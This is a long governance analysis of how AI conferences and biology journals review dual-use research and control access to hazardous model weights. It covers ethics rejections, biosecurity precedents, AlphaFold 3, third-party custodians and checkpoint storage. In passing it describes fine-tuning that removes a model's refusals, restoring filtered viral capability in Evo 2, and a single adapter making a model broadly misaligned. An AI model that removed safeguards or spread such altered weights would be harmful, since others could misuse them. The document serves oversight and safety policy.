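ACL 2025 had the most ethics rejections, at 10 of the 154 papers reviewed (6.5%). Another 68 papers had minor issues and 24 had no real issues, but these three groups don't cover all 154 papers. ACL advises ethics chairs to count papers that failed on both scientific and ethical grounds as ethics rejections, so some of the 10 might have been rejected on scientific grounds alone. Even so, the rate is far higher than the one in 250 at NeurIPS 2021.

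None of these figures show how many of the papers released a hazardous model. The conditions that conferences have described were not about releasing hazardous models. At NeurIPS in 2020, some authors had to write more about risks and mitigation, and others had to remove problematic datasets. Most of NAACL's conditions in 2021 were about research on human participants or compliance with websites' terms of service.

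### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds in 2020?

Sources disagree on whether the rules of NeurIPS 2020 allowed the four rejections. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. But the chairs wrote, in a statement quoted by Computational Complexity, that the four were rejected "because of ethical considerations", and only papers with strong technical reviews had gone to the ethics reviewers.

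The confusion probably comes from two NeurIPS documents. NeurIPS assured authors in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of its broader-impact statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject submissions for ethical considerations. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) describes these as conflicting, but both can be true if the assurance covers poorly written statements and the warning covers harmful research. The chairs' account is the best evidence of what happened, and it suggests that ethics was decisive for those four papers.

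### Why conditional acceptance matters most

When a conference accepts a paper without conditions, the authors decide how to respond to the ethics reviewer's suggestions. Liu and colleagues found that NeurIPS 2021 organisers verified changes before acceptance only if the acceptance was conditional. NeurIPS accepted about 42 flagged papers that year and imposed ethical conditions on eight. For most of the others, the authors only had to promise in their reply to make changes.

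EMNLP 2022's ethics chairs made the same distinction, recording 15 conditional acceptances and another 29 papers accepted with specific ethics comments "but no compliance checks". If one of those comments had asked a team to restrict access to its model, nobody would have checked whether the team did.

Under ACL's 2021 rules, the ethics committee reads the final version of each conditionally accepted paper, and the conference rejects the paper if the authors have not met the conditions. At NAACL that year, the organisers offered to comment on revised versions before the deadline for final papers but accepted no changes afterwards. NeurIPS assigned the checking to area chairs in 2020. Authors this close to publication will usually do what the conference asks. All eight conditionally accepted papers at NeurIPS 2021 were eventually accepted.

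The deadline for final versions limits what changes a conference can ask for. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected a single main-track paper on ethical grounds because the chairs thought the authors could not make the necessary changes in time. Authors asked to retrain a model without dangerous data could easily miss the deadline too. Putting a download page behind an access form takes much less time, so it works well as a condition of acceptance.

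The wording of the condition also matters. Suppose an ethics reviewer is worried about a voice cloner. The authors can meet a requirement to discuss safeguards by adding a paragraph, and still leave the model open to everyone. If the condition is instead that only approved users can download the weights, the area chair can check this by trying the link before confirming the acceptance.

### Is a conference the right place for this?

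The 2021 NAACL program chairs concluded that a conference committee "is not the best group" to ensure that research is ethical. They argued that by the time a paper arrives, it is too late to change how the researchers treated participants. They wanted to leave most of the work to institutional review boards (the university committees that approve research on people) and questions about terms of service to universities' legal departments. They suggested a permanent ACL board for authors without access to either.

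Their argument is convincing for consent and data collection, which researchers cannot go back and redo, but less so for hazardous models. ACL Rolling Review points out that institutional review boards in the United States deal with research involving human participants. A student who fine-tunes a chat model until it stops refusing requests may have no participants, so the project could reach publication without any board reviewing it.

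The chairs' complaint about timing also applies less to the release of models. If the authors have not yet shared the weights, they can still decide who gets them after the experiments are over, and a conference can make acceptance depend on that decision. A permanent board like the one the NAACL chairs proposed could advise on difficult models before submission, when authors have more time to change their plans and reviewers are not working to a deadline.

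## Journal policies on dual-use research and how they treat AI models

Biology journals have consulted outside experts about dangerous papers for more than twenty years. Their editors can commission a separate review of the security risk, hold a manuscript for months and refuse to publish it. But publishers wrote their policies with pathogens in mind, and editors seldom use them. The policies rarely mention software, and none of those compared below mentions model weights.

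### How the policies began

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents added a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including vaccinated ones, and critics feared that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier. That autumn, there were anthrax attacks by post in the United States. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) recounts how some scientists then warned that governments might impose harsh controls on publishing if biologists did nothing themselves.

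In early 2003, 32 editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines. They would modify a paper, or reject it if necessary, when the potential harm of publishing outweighed the potential benefit to society. They also wanted papers to include enough detail for others to verify the results, according to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. These aims conflict whenever the method itself is dangerous.

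The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on dual-use research. The board's 2007 definition of dual-use research of concern could include a trained model, since it covers "knowledge, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply. The government's 2012 and 2014 rules were much narrower. They applied only to seven types of experiment in federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

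In 2011, editors at *Science* and *Nature* asked the advisory board for an opinion on two papers about the H5N1 bird flu virus. Two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) recounts. It wanted the journals to remove the details needed to repeat the experiments.

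Under the board's plan, people with a proven need to know would still have received the full papers. But one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and no authority was both able and willing to decide who qualified, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014). A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 favoured full publication. The authors revised their manuscripts, the board changed its advice, and both papers appeared that year.

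In 2012, *Nature*'s editors decided that the journal would not redact key findings or distribute them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, its editor at the time, later explained to the National Academies that someone would have to hold the data, set the criteria for access, judge each request and keep the information confidential after a university had received it. He said other scientists would also find it harder to check the work. Anyone who wants to restrict access to a model's weights has to solve the same problems.

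### How dual-use review works

Springer Nature publishes *Nature* and many other journals. Its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, applies to manuscripts containing information that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or security, crops, animals or the environment.

Review starts with the authors, whom Springer Nature expects to know about dual-use concerns in their work and to take steps to minimise misuse. Where regulations exist, authors should disclose whether the study falls under them and name the authority that approved it, with a reference number. This works for a laboratory that needs a permit to handle a dangerous virus, but a group that fine-tunes a chat model usually needs no permit and so has nothing to disclose.

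The editor's staff then screen the manuscript. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, has one of the best-documented procedures, and conferences have nothing comparable. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for the names of pathogens and toxins on a US government list, while a person works through a set of questions. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the paper and can pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the US biosecurity board.

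If a concern remains, the editor can seek outside advice. Springer Nature can require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk alone. But the virologist Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors are properly trained to recognise dual-use research of concern, and that few people are qualified to make decisions about it. He thought it unfair to expect journals to screen for it and wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects before they start.

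The editor then decides. Springer Nature declines a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit, and it can correct, retract or remove one that it has already published. It expects this to be necessary "only very rarely". Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research* (2011) lists four options that editors discussed at a meeting with the biosecurity board:

- publish the paper unchanged
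- remove harmful details and publish the rest
- publish it with a commentary that puts the work in context
- reject it

All four options concern the paper's text. An editor who thinks a paper is safe to print but its model should go only to vetted researchers needs a fifth option, which is to publish the paper on condition that the authors restrict access to the model.

### Which policies mention software, code or weights?

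The comparison includes Springer Nature's policy, the American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist* (2022), the ethics guidelines of the machine-learning journal TMLR, and Science Editor's summary of how *Science* handled dual-use papers in 2011. *Science* may have changed its procedure since then.

| Journal or publisher | What an editor or reviewer looks for | Software, code or weights |
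|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Information that someone could directly misapply | None named |
| *Science*, 2011 | Authors' own declaration of a possible concern | None named in the summary |
| ASM journals | Listed pathogens and toxins, and seven kinds of experimental result | Code, but only as something to share |
| TMLR | Possible harm from a "research artifact or application" | None named, but an artifact could be a model |

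Springer Nature's policy is worded broadly enough for an editor to act on a model. Weights are a form of information, and the policy's examples of biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats are explicitly not a complete list. But the policy does not prompt editors to ask whether a paper comes with a model or who can download it. It requires authors to describe containment for material that could cause harm outside the laboratory. An editor who saw the analogy could ask authors to describe how they restrict access to dangerous weights.

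ASM's checklist is more detailed and fits AI models less well. One of its eight biosecurity questions is about whether the manuscript focuses on a listed pathogen or toxin. The other seven are about whether the experiments led to outcomes such as greater virulence, resistance to a useful drug or a wider range of hosts. A paper that introduces a general tool for designing viruses might report no such experiments, so an editor could truthfully answer "no" to all eight. ASM also uses the checklist to tell editors to look for a statement on where readers can find the code needed to replicate the study, so an editor who followed it exactly could press authors to share a dangerous tool.

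Among the journals in this section, TMLR has the guidelines that best cover AI models but the weakest procedure for dealing with a dangerous one. Under the guidelines, which were adapted from the 2021 NeurIPS ones, authors should discuss the possible harms of their work, including weapons, security holes, fraud and impersonation, and explain how to reduce them. A paper on a new attack should come with defences. But TMLR relies on its ordinary reviewers to comment on these matters, mainly so that authors can improve the paper, and the guidelines include no step for consulting a security expert. TMLR reserves rejection for rare cases in which a submission violates key ethical principles.

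Hurst and Bobier (2025) examined the editorial policies of leading journals and found dual-use policies at roughly half of the life-science journals but only 22% of the AI journals.

Editors can apply dual-use review to computational work even if no rule mentions it. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a mathematical model of an attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin, along with an editorial explaining the decision. Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman described the case to the National Academies as a sign of things to come. They pointed out that people who do this kind of work often know little about biosafety rules and are outside the settings where biosafety committees operate. The same is true of many machine-learning groups.

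### How often editors review and refuse papers

Few journals publish figures, and most of those available are old. The first two rows of the table below come from Rappert, and the third comes from figures Campbell gave the National Academies.

| Journals | Period | Manuscripts | Identified for dual-use assessment | Refused because of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, a sample | After the 2003 guidelines, to about 2007 | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
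| Nature Publishing Group, biology | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature* | 2015 and 2016 | – | 6 | 0 |

Gordon and colleagues report that, as of February 2023, the American Society for Microbiology's journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

The Nature group flagged about one manuscript in 2,600. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged about 0.6% of main-track submissions for inappropriate applications and impact, roughly 16 times the Nature group's rate. The comparison is crude because the NeurIPS category covered much more than security threats. Still, the small share of papers that conferences flag is weak evidence that they overlook misuse more than journals do.

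None of the 34 papers in the last two rows was refused, but the true refusal rate for papers that reach this stage could still be as high as about 8%. Nightingale recalls in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015) that one editor at an international meeting in 2008 reported rejecting two manuscripts on dual-use grounds. One described powders that, mixed with smallpox virus, would confuse the usual tests for it. The journal rejected it because the author would not change it enough to satisfy the editor, and another journal published it. The other manuscript, a computer study like the paper on the milk supply, modelled the release of anthrax in the air, including the best weather for an attack.

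Nightingale was replying to an editorial that cited a survey of 127 chief editors, none of whom had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. One reason may be that few journals had a dual-use policy or had reviewed dual-use papers. In an earlier survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues, 12 of the 155 life-science journals that replied (7.7%) had a written dual-use policy, and 9 (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term.

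Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because US spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of that money paid for the sort of work likely to cause concern. Dangerous papers may really be rare, or screeners may not recognise them. Rappert also points out that nobody had specified how to weigh future harms against future benefits, and editors without a method for doing so will usually publish.

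When editors do act, they usually request or add material. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) reports that editors have almost always published disputed virus research in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021), the best-known disputes all ended in publication, including those over the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS also mostly asked authors to add material.

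Editors sometimes persuade authors to leave details out, and people outside the journal may not know. In a commentary in *Health Security*, Resnik has argued for more transparency about journals' dual-use reviews. Even yearly counts of the papers reviewed, changed and refused, along with the number that came with a model, would help show whether editors are applying these policies to AI.

### What authors can hold back themselves

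In March 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a Springer Nature journal, published a short article by Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The team worked for a small American drug company and had a model that proposes new molecules. Its scoring system normally penalises molecules that are likely to be toxic. The team changed it to reward toxicity, and in less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not make any of them.

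The article clearly falls under Springer Nature's policy, which covers chemical threats. It also shows that the text of a paper can reveal little about how dangerous a model is. An editor would gain little by removing the idea of reversing the score, since any chemist who used such a model could think of it. The list of molecules and the altered model would help an attacker far more, and the team published neither. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) uses the experiment to argue that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern such threats, and that the social setting of the science matters too. The safeguard in this case was the team's own restraint, and a less careful group could have posted the altered model on a sharing site the day the article appeared.

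Developers of biological design models have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, published by Nguyen and colleagues in *Science* in November 2024, describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the DNA of bacteria, other simple microbes and the viruses that infect them. The team released the model's weights openly but excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data.

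The developers of Evo 2, the larger successor to Evo, again excluded certain viruses from the training data and tested whether the exclusion worked. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) reports that the model predicts the sequences of those viruses poorly. Editors can ask any team that relies on filtered data for this kind of test, because it takes far less time than retraining the model.

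Unlike an access form, filtering training data still works after someone has downloaded the model, but it can be partly undone. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and restored some of the ability that filtering had removed. Filtering therefore increases the skill and effort an attacker needs but does not remove the risk. It also has to happen before training, long before an editor sees the manuscript. If a team has not filtered its data, an editor can realistically only ask it to restrict access or withhold the weights.

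### AlphaFold 3 and the reasons for secrecy

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024. The model, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. AlphaFold 2 had come with open code, but AlphaFold 3's code and weights were not available, and scientists could use the model only through a website.

Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper, did not get the code despite repeated requests, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Dunbrack and others sent *Nature* a letter of protest within a week of publication, and more than 1,000 scientists signed it, as GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports. The signatories objected that a journal applies its code-sharing rules unequally when it does not enforce them.

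In an editorial that month, *AlphaFold3* (2024), *Nature* addressed why it had published the paper without its code. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, appeared to suggest to reporters that biosecurity and ethics were among the reasons. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from a society of biochemists, points out that DeepMind had not explicitly given these reasons. The company initially said that a website balanced access for researchers against its own commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs.

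The later release looks more like a response to the commercial concern. DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper, but gives the weights only to academics. Applicants fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval (Goddard 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). The ban on commercial use protects the drug business directly but would do little to stop a bioterrorist. Checking applicants' university affiliations could help both to protect that business and to prevent misuse.

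An editor needs to know whether a model is being withheld for safety or commercial reasons, because each calls for a different arrangement. If the concern is safety, a biosecurity expert should judge how dangerous the model is and who should have access to it. If the concern is commercial, *Nature* is waiving its rules on code for a company, and its readers can judge whether the paper was worth the exception. Springer Nature's dual-use policy does not require an editor to publish the reasons for either decision.

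Dunbrack's experience also matters for hazardous models, because a reviewer who has only the manuscript cannot check how easily the model produces something dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

### A third party takes charge of the files

A 2025 paper in *Science* dealt with Campbell's objections more directly. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues, tested the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. The team, led by Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins. The screening software missed many of the redesigned versions because their sequences were so unfamiliar. The team then worked with the software's developers on a fix, after which the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still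 work. The team ran these tests on computers and did not make the proteins.

The team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva, and *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of open release. Full publication would have given attackers sequences that could get past any company that had not updated its software, but other scientists could not have checked the conclusions if they had been published alone.

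IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement whose terms depend on the tier and can include confidentiality.

| | AlphaFold 3 weights | Wittmann and colleagues' data and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the files | Google DeepMind | IBBIS |
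| Who decides on requests | Google DeepMind | Expert committee at IBBIS |
| Who can apply | Academics, for non-commercial use | Researchers with a legitimate purpose |
| Who pays | Google DeepMind | Microsoft, through an endowment |

Having a third party such as IBBIS manage access has two advantages. IBBIS has no drug business to protect and no reason to refuse a rival group that wants to test the paper's claims. It can also keep answering requests after the authors change jobs, whereas a student running an access form may stop reading the emails after graduating.

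The arrangement has so far covered sequences and code, and the AI tools the team used were already public. It would work the same way for weights, though an approved user could pass the file on, a weakness Solaiman identified in all gated models. An agreement makes sharing the file riskier for the user but does not prevent it.

### What third-party access costs

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the long-term cost of storing the material. Storing a seven-billion-parameter model costs only a few dollars a year, and the larger expense is the time people spend on requests.

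If each request took two hours of staff checking and half an hour from each of three experts, a model that attracted 300 requests a year would need 1,050 hours of work, more than half of a full-time job. A model as popular as AlphaFold 3 might attract ten times as many requests and need about six full-time people. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a university group could not simply copy the Microsoft arrangement. The work would also outlast most research grants, which end after a few years, because the weights stay dangerous for as long as someone could use them.

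Publishers could jointly fund one organisation to hold files for all of them. In September 2025, WHO brought together publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to discuss dual-use research. The conclusions in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* include stronger management of sensitive data and code, more expertise in emerging fields and closer agreement on how to assess risk. A shared repository would serve all three aims, since its committee would see requests from many journals and gain experience that no single editor has.

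In the United States, researchers who restrict access to their results as a precaution can also take on extra legal work. Export rules exempt research results that are published openly, but a team that accepts restrictions on sharing can lose this exemption, according to the National Academies. For work on controlled pathogens or toxins, the team might then need a licence to send the restricted files to a colleague abroad, although it would not need one to post the same files publicly.

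The delay to other researchers is probably the smallest of these drawbacks. A wait of two or three days for access to AlphaFold 3 is tolerable for a project that takes months. A committee that meets once a quarter would be a real obstacle, so an editor who agrees to third-party access should find out how quickly requests will be answered.

### A journal's hold compared with a conference's

Journals can be as fast as conferences. ASM journals take 31 days on average to reach a first decision and 90 days to go from submission to publication, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Why publish with ASM*. The first figure may include papers that editors reject without review. NeurIPS authors in 2026 waited 77 days for their reviews and 141 days for a decision. A journal editor can also delay one difficult paper without holding up the rest. Journals held the bird flu papers until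 2012 while two expert bodies considered them. A conference with a fixed date in December could not have waited without dropping the papers from its programme.

If the first revision puts a model behind a form that approves everyone automatically, the editor can also send the paper back again and ask for real vetting.

Authors who dislike an editor's conditions can take their paper elsewhere, as the smallpox manuscript's author did. Editors at the 2011 meeting described in Science Editor discussed whether to warn other journals about a paper they had rejected for dual-use reasons, and left the decision to be made case by case. Machine-learning researchers have even more alternatives, since they can submit to the next conference within months.

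Journals' rules on sharing data and code can also work against safety. Since 2021, *PLOS Computational Biology* has required authors to share the code behind their results unless they have legal or ethical reasons not to. Such rules are nearly always good for science, and a safety exception does little harm if editors grant it openly. An author who wants one should have to state in the paper who holds the weights, who decides on requests for access, how long a decision takes and who will take over if that person or organisation stops. Most journals could ask for this in the data availability statement they already require, without writing a new policy.

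## Whether review examines how checkpoints are stored and shared

An availability statement that names who holds a model's weights covers only the copy that readers can request. The authors usually have several other copies, and if one leaks, vetting the readers who request access achieves little. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both have rules on storing personal or sensitive data, but neither asks authors how they protect the weights of a hazardous model.

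### One model, many copies

A university group might train a model to design viral proteins and plan to share it only with vetted researchers. Training runs on a shared computing cluster and saves a checkpoint to the same folder every few hours. A student's settings determine who else on the cluster can read that folder. The student sends the best checkpoint to collaborators at another university. When the group submits its paper, it puts a copy behind an anonymous link for reviewers. After acceptance, it uploads the model to a public hub such as Hugging Face, behind an access form. An approved user then fine-tunes the model and posts the new version for anyone to download.

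The table shows what authors and reviewers have to consider at each stage. The journal column combines Springer Nature's dual-use policy with the usual statements on data and code.

| Stage | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | Journals | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors save the model on a cluster | Encryption and other protection for sensitive data | Storage standards for personal data | Containment of material that could cause harm outside the laboratory | The university's computing staff |
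| Authors copy it to collaborators | Secure distribution of data | Terms for distributing artifacts | No specific question about weights | The lead author or the university |
| Authors link it for reviewers | Anonymous links, and confidentiality for code and data | No checklist question | Referees' comments on code | Reviewers and chairs |
| Authors post it on a public hub | Safeguards and controlled use | Risks, licence and intended use | Data and code availability, dual-use risk | Anyone with the link |
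| Strangers fine-tune it | A licence that gives intended use and limits | A suggestion to cite work on monitoring misuse | No specific question about later versions | The hub's staff, if the new version is public |

Reviewers can open a link, but they cannot log in to a university's cluster or search a collaborator's laptop. The computing staff could check the cluster, but they are not involved in peer review and probably don't know that one folder among thousands contains a dangerous model.

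Secure storage matters most when authors plan to vet users or withhold the model, because a leak of any copy would bypass those restrictions. If they plan to release the model to everyone, a leak a few weeks earlier changes little. Unfinished checkpoints need the same care as the final one. Groups that train a model to refuse dangerous requests usually do so near the end, so earlier checkpoints lack that protection.

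### What the storage clauses protect

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has a clause headed "Secure and privacy-preserving data storage & distribution". Under it, authors should use privacy protocols, encryption and anonymization to reduce "the risk of data leakage or theft", and take stronger measures for more sensitive data, such as biometric or medical data. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook repeats the clause word for word.

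The NeurIPS clause on storage is evidently about people's privacy. Encryption would protect model weights from theft as well as it protects patient records, but anonymization makes sense for medical files and does nothing for a model that designs toxins. The neighbouring clauses also suggest that the omission of models matters, since those on documentation and licences mention both data and models, while the storage clause mentions only data. The next clause covers models with a high risk of misuse, but only how authors should release them. Neither clause therefore covers a hazardous model that its authors have decided not to release.

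A broad reading of the storage clause could cover the weights of models trained on private data. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a thief who takes a model trained on hospital records may also get some of the records. Even this reading would not cover a virus design model trained on public genomes, because its theft would violate nobody's privacy.

ACL's wording is narrower but more demanding. Under item B4 of ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, on personal and offensive content, a paper that uses any personal data should specify "the standards applied for its storage and processing". Readers would then learn something about storage, which the NeurIPS clause does not guarantee. But a team that trains a toxic model on text generated by another model may have no personal data, so it could complete B4 properly without saying where it keeps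 the text or the weights.

It is hard to tell whether anyone enforces these clauses. None of the following sources describes a venue inspecting how authors store weights: the NeurIPS Code and its 2026 guidance for authors and reviewers, the ACL checklist, the 2026 artifact rules of the USENIX Security conference, and *Nature*'s referee reports on one deliberately misaligned model. Most of these documents are rules rather than records of what happened, and none would show whether a chair had privately asked a team to move its weights to an encrypted drive.

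A conference can't audit the computers of thousands of research groups, and doing so would reveal the authors' names. A question on the form is more realistic. Authors who restrict access to a model could state who else can read the files, whether they are encrypted, and what will happen to the unfinished checkpoints. Some authors would answer carelessly, but a student who had never checked the folder's settings might do so before answering.

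### What reviewers can open

In its code and data guidelines, NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit the code behind their main experimental results. The guidelines cover training code, evaluation code and software dependencies but do not mention weights. NeurIPS also recommends that papers that introduce a new dataset describe any access restrictions, but it has no matching recommendation for new models.

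The 100-megabyte limit on the attached ZIP file keeps out whole language models, but not adapters, which are files of changes that a user applies to an existing model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Such a file fits easily into the ZIP. If the ZIP contains one and the underlying model is public, everyone who can open the submission has a working copy of the altered model.

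NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submitted code or use it for anything but the review. Its confidentiality rules do not mention deleting the files afterwards. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material. NeurIPS warns those who read it that nobody has vetted the code, advises them to run it in an isolated environment, and reminds them that external links may record their IP address. This advice is sensible protection for reviewers, but it also gives cautious reviewers good reason not to open a link to the model.

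Reviewers get more access in the Evaluations and Datasets track. According to its call for papers, reviewers must be able to access new datasets at submission without asking the lead researcher, and NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if they can't. The same applies to code when the main contribution is a reusable tool. Software automatically tries to access each dataset, and reviewers get a report that includes whether the link works.

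NeurIPS already runs the kind of automated access check that would be useful for hazardous models. But the software is used to find datasets that are too hard to get, so it would pass a hazardous model even if access to it was too open.

NeurIPS comes closest to checking for excessive access with an example in the track's reviewing guidelines. It tells reviewers to request an ethics review if a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack "the appropriate gated access" and they don't know the field well enough to help. This example shows that a reviewer can treat an open download as an ethical problem in itself. NeurIPS could easily add a second example about a model.

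NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to gate a dataset only as an exception, when gating is necessary for the public good. The access procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, let people in quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS checks whether the gating is necessary and how open and efficient the procedure is. Its model for such a procedure is PhysioNet, a repository of medical data whose users must first learn how to handle data about people.

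These conditions suit medical records, where the main worry is careless handling, but they would suit a hazardous model badly. An access form set up by a university group for a few dozen qualified biologists would fail the openness and permanence tests, though it might be the safest arrangement available. The rules apply to datasets, so they do not prevent anyone from restricting access to model weights, but they would mislead a chair who used them to judge a model.

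Authors who submit a gated dataset can keep reviewers anonymous by creating an account with permission to view it and giving reviewers the login. The main track could use the same method to let reviewers test a gated model anonymously, though they still could not test how people who request access are vetted.

### Does access at submission push authors to share early?

Review examines how some datasets are stored and shared. The track's hosting guidelines recommend four platforms. NeurIPS requires authors who use Hugging Face or OpenML to make their data public by the time they submit. Those who use Harvard Dataverse or Kaggle can keep it private and give reviewers a special link. Authors can also host the data themselves, as long as reviewers can access it.

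A group that submitted through Hugging Face in 2026 made its dataset public months before NeurIPS announced its decisions, even if it later rejected the paper. A group that chose Kaggle could keep its dataset private until the deadline for final versions. Authors can avoid early release, but only if they notice this difference between platforms. Many machine-learning groups already keep their work on Hugging Face.

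None of this applies directly to weights, but it affects hazardous models in two ways. First, fine-tuning takes so little compute that a small dataset of harmful answers can be most of what someone needs to recreate a model. Second, the track requires code at submission for reusable tools, including data generators. If the generator is itself a trained model, such as one that writes toxic text, reviewers presumably need its weights to run it. The track also requires the code and datasets for accepted papers to be public by the final deadline, and authors might reasonably conclude that this includes the weights.

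NeurIPS reserves the right to remove a dataset from the conference if changes made after the deadline invalidate the reviews. A team that discovers dangerous records in its dataset during review should therefore consult the chairs before deleting them.

Under these rules, NeurIPS penalises authors far more readily for sharing too little than for sharing too much. The rules alone are not evidence of how many authors would have shared their data later without them.

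### How a security conference inspects artifacts

Computer security researchers have long published papers that come with working attacks, so their conferences have more experience with dangerous files. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the largest, has a separate committee that opens the artifacts authors share, and it explicitly counts models as artifacts.

The 2026 USENIX call for papers requires each submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that lists every artifact needed to evaluate the paper and how reviewers can get it. Authors who leave something out must explain why. Acceptable reasons include licence restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the risk that someone will use an attack before defences are in place.

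If reviewers disagree with the explanation, the authors must hand over the artifact or USENIX rejects the paper. After conditional acceptance, the artifact committee checks that everything the authors promised is at a permanent public address and matches what they originally submitted. In the second round of 2026, authors learned of their acceptance on 14 May and had until 21 May to submit their artifacts. The committee's decisions were due on 9 June, two days before the final papers were due. Authors can also ask the committee to run the artifacts and try to reproduce the results.

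For sensitive material, USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature of Zenodo, a public research archive that stores files permanently and lets authors decide who can open them. Authors must still publish everything else, so a team with a dangerous model would put the weights in a restricted repository and the harmless code in a public one. If authors restrict files that are not sensitive, USENIX withdraws the acceptance.

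USENIX also requires committee members to keep artifacts confidential and bars them from retaining any part after the evaluation. Authors must flag artifacts that are destructive by design so that the committee can take precautions before running them. NeurIPS could adopt both rules by adding a few lines to its handbook.

USENIX is mainly concerned with making research reproducible. The passage on "artifact storage" in its *Submission instructions* covers keeping files for a long time and making them easy to find. USENIX does not accept GitHub or personal websites as the final location, because authors can delete what they put there. This is right for most research, but a team that later regrets openly releasing a hazardous model has already promised to keep the files available, which rules out deleting them, one of the few options it would otherwise have.

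The accepted reason for withholding an attack also fits AI models imperfectly, because it assumes that a defence will arrive and the authors can then release the attack. A software company can fix a flaw and send its customers an update, but nobody can do that for a downloaded chat model without refusals, so releasing one might never become safe.

Other security conferences are less strict. NDSS makes artifact evaluation optional in 2026, and IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share their artifacts. Even USENIX doesn't require authors to justify publishing a file, only keeping one private. Its committee would still be well placed to check a gated model, because it opens the link before the final paper is due. It would only need to confirm that a stranger can't download the weights.

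### A proposal for secure review at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a way for reviewers to examine material too dangerous to publish. They are concerned about companies that publish claims such as "our model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" but withhold the tests behind them. Authors would list each such claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

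| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the paper can then claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, for everyone | Its full conclusion |
| Controlled | Public release is risky but confidential review is possible | The evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
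| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

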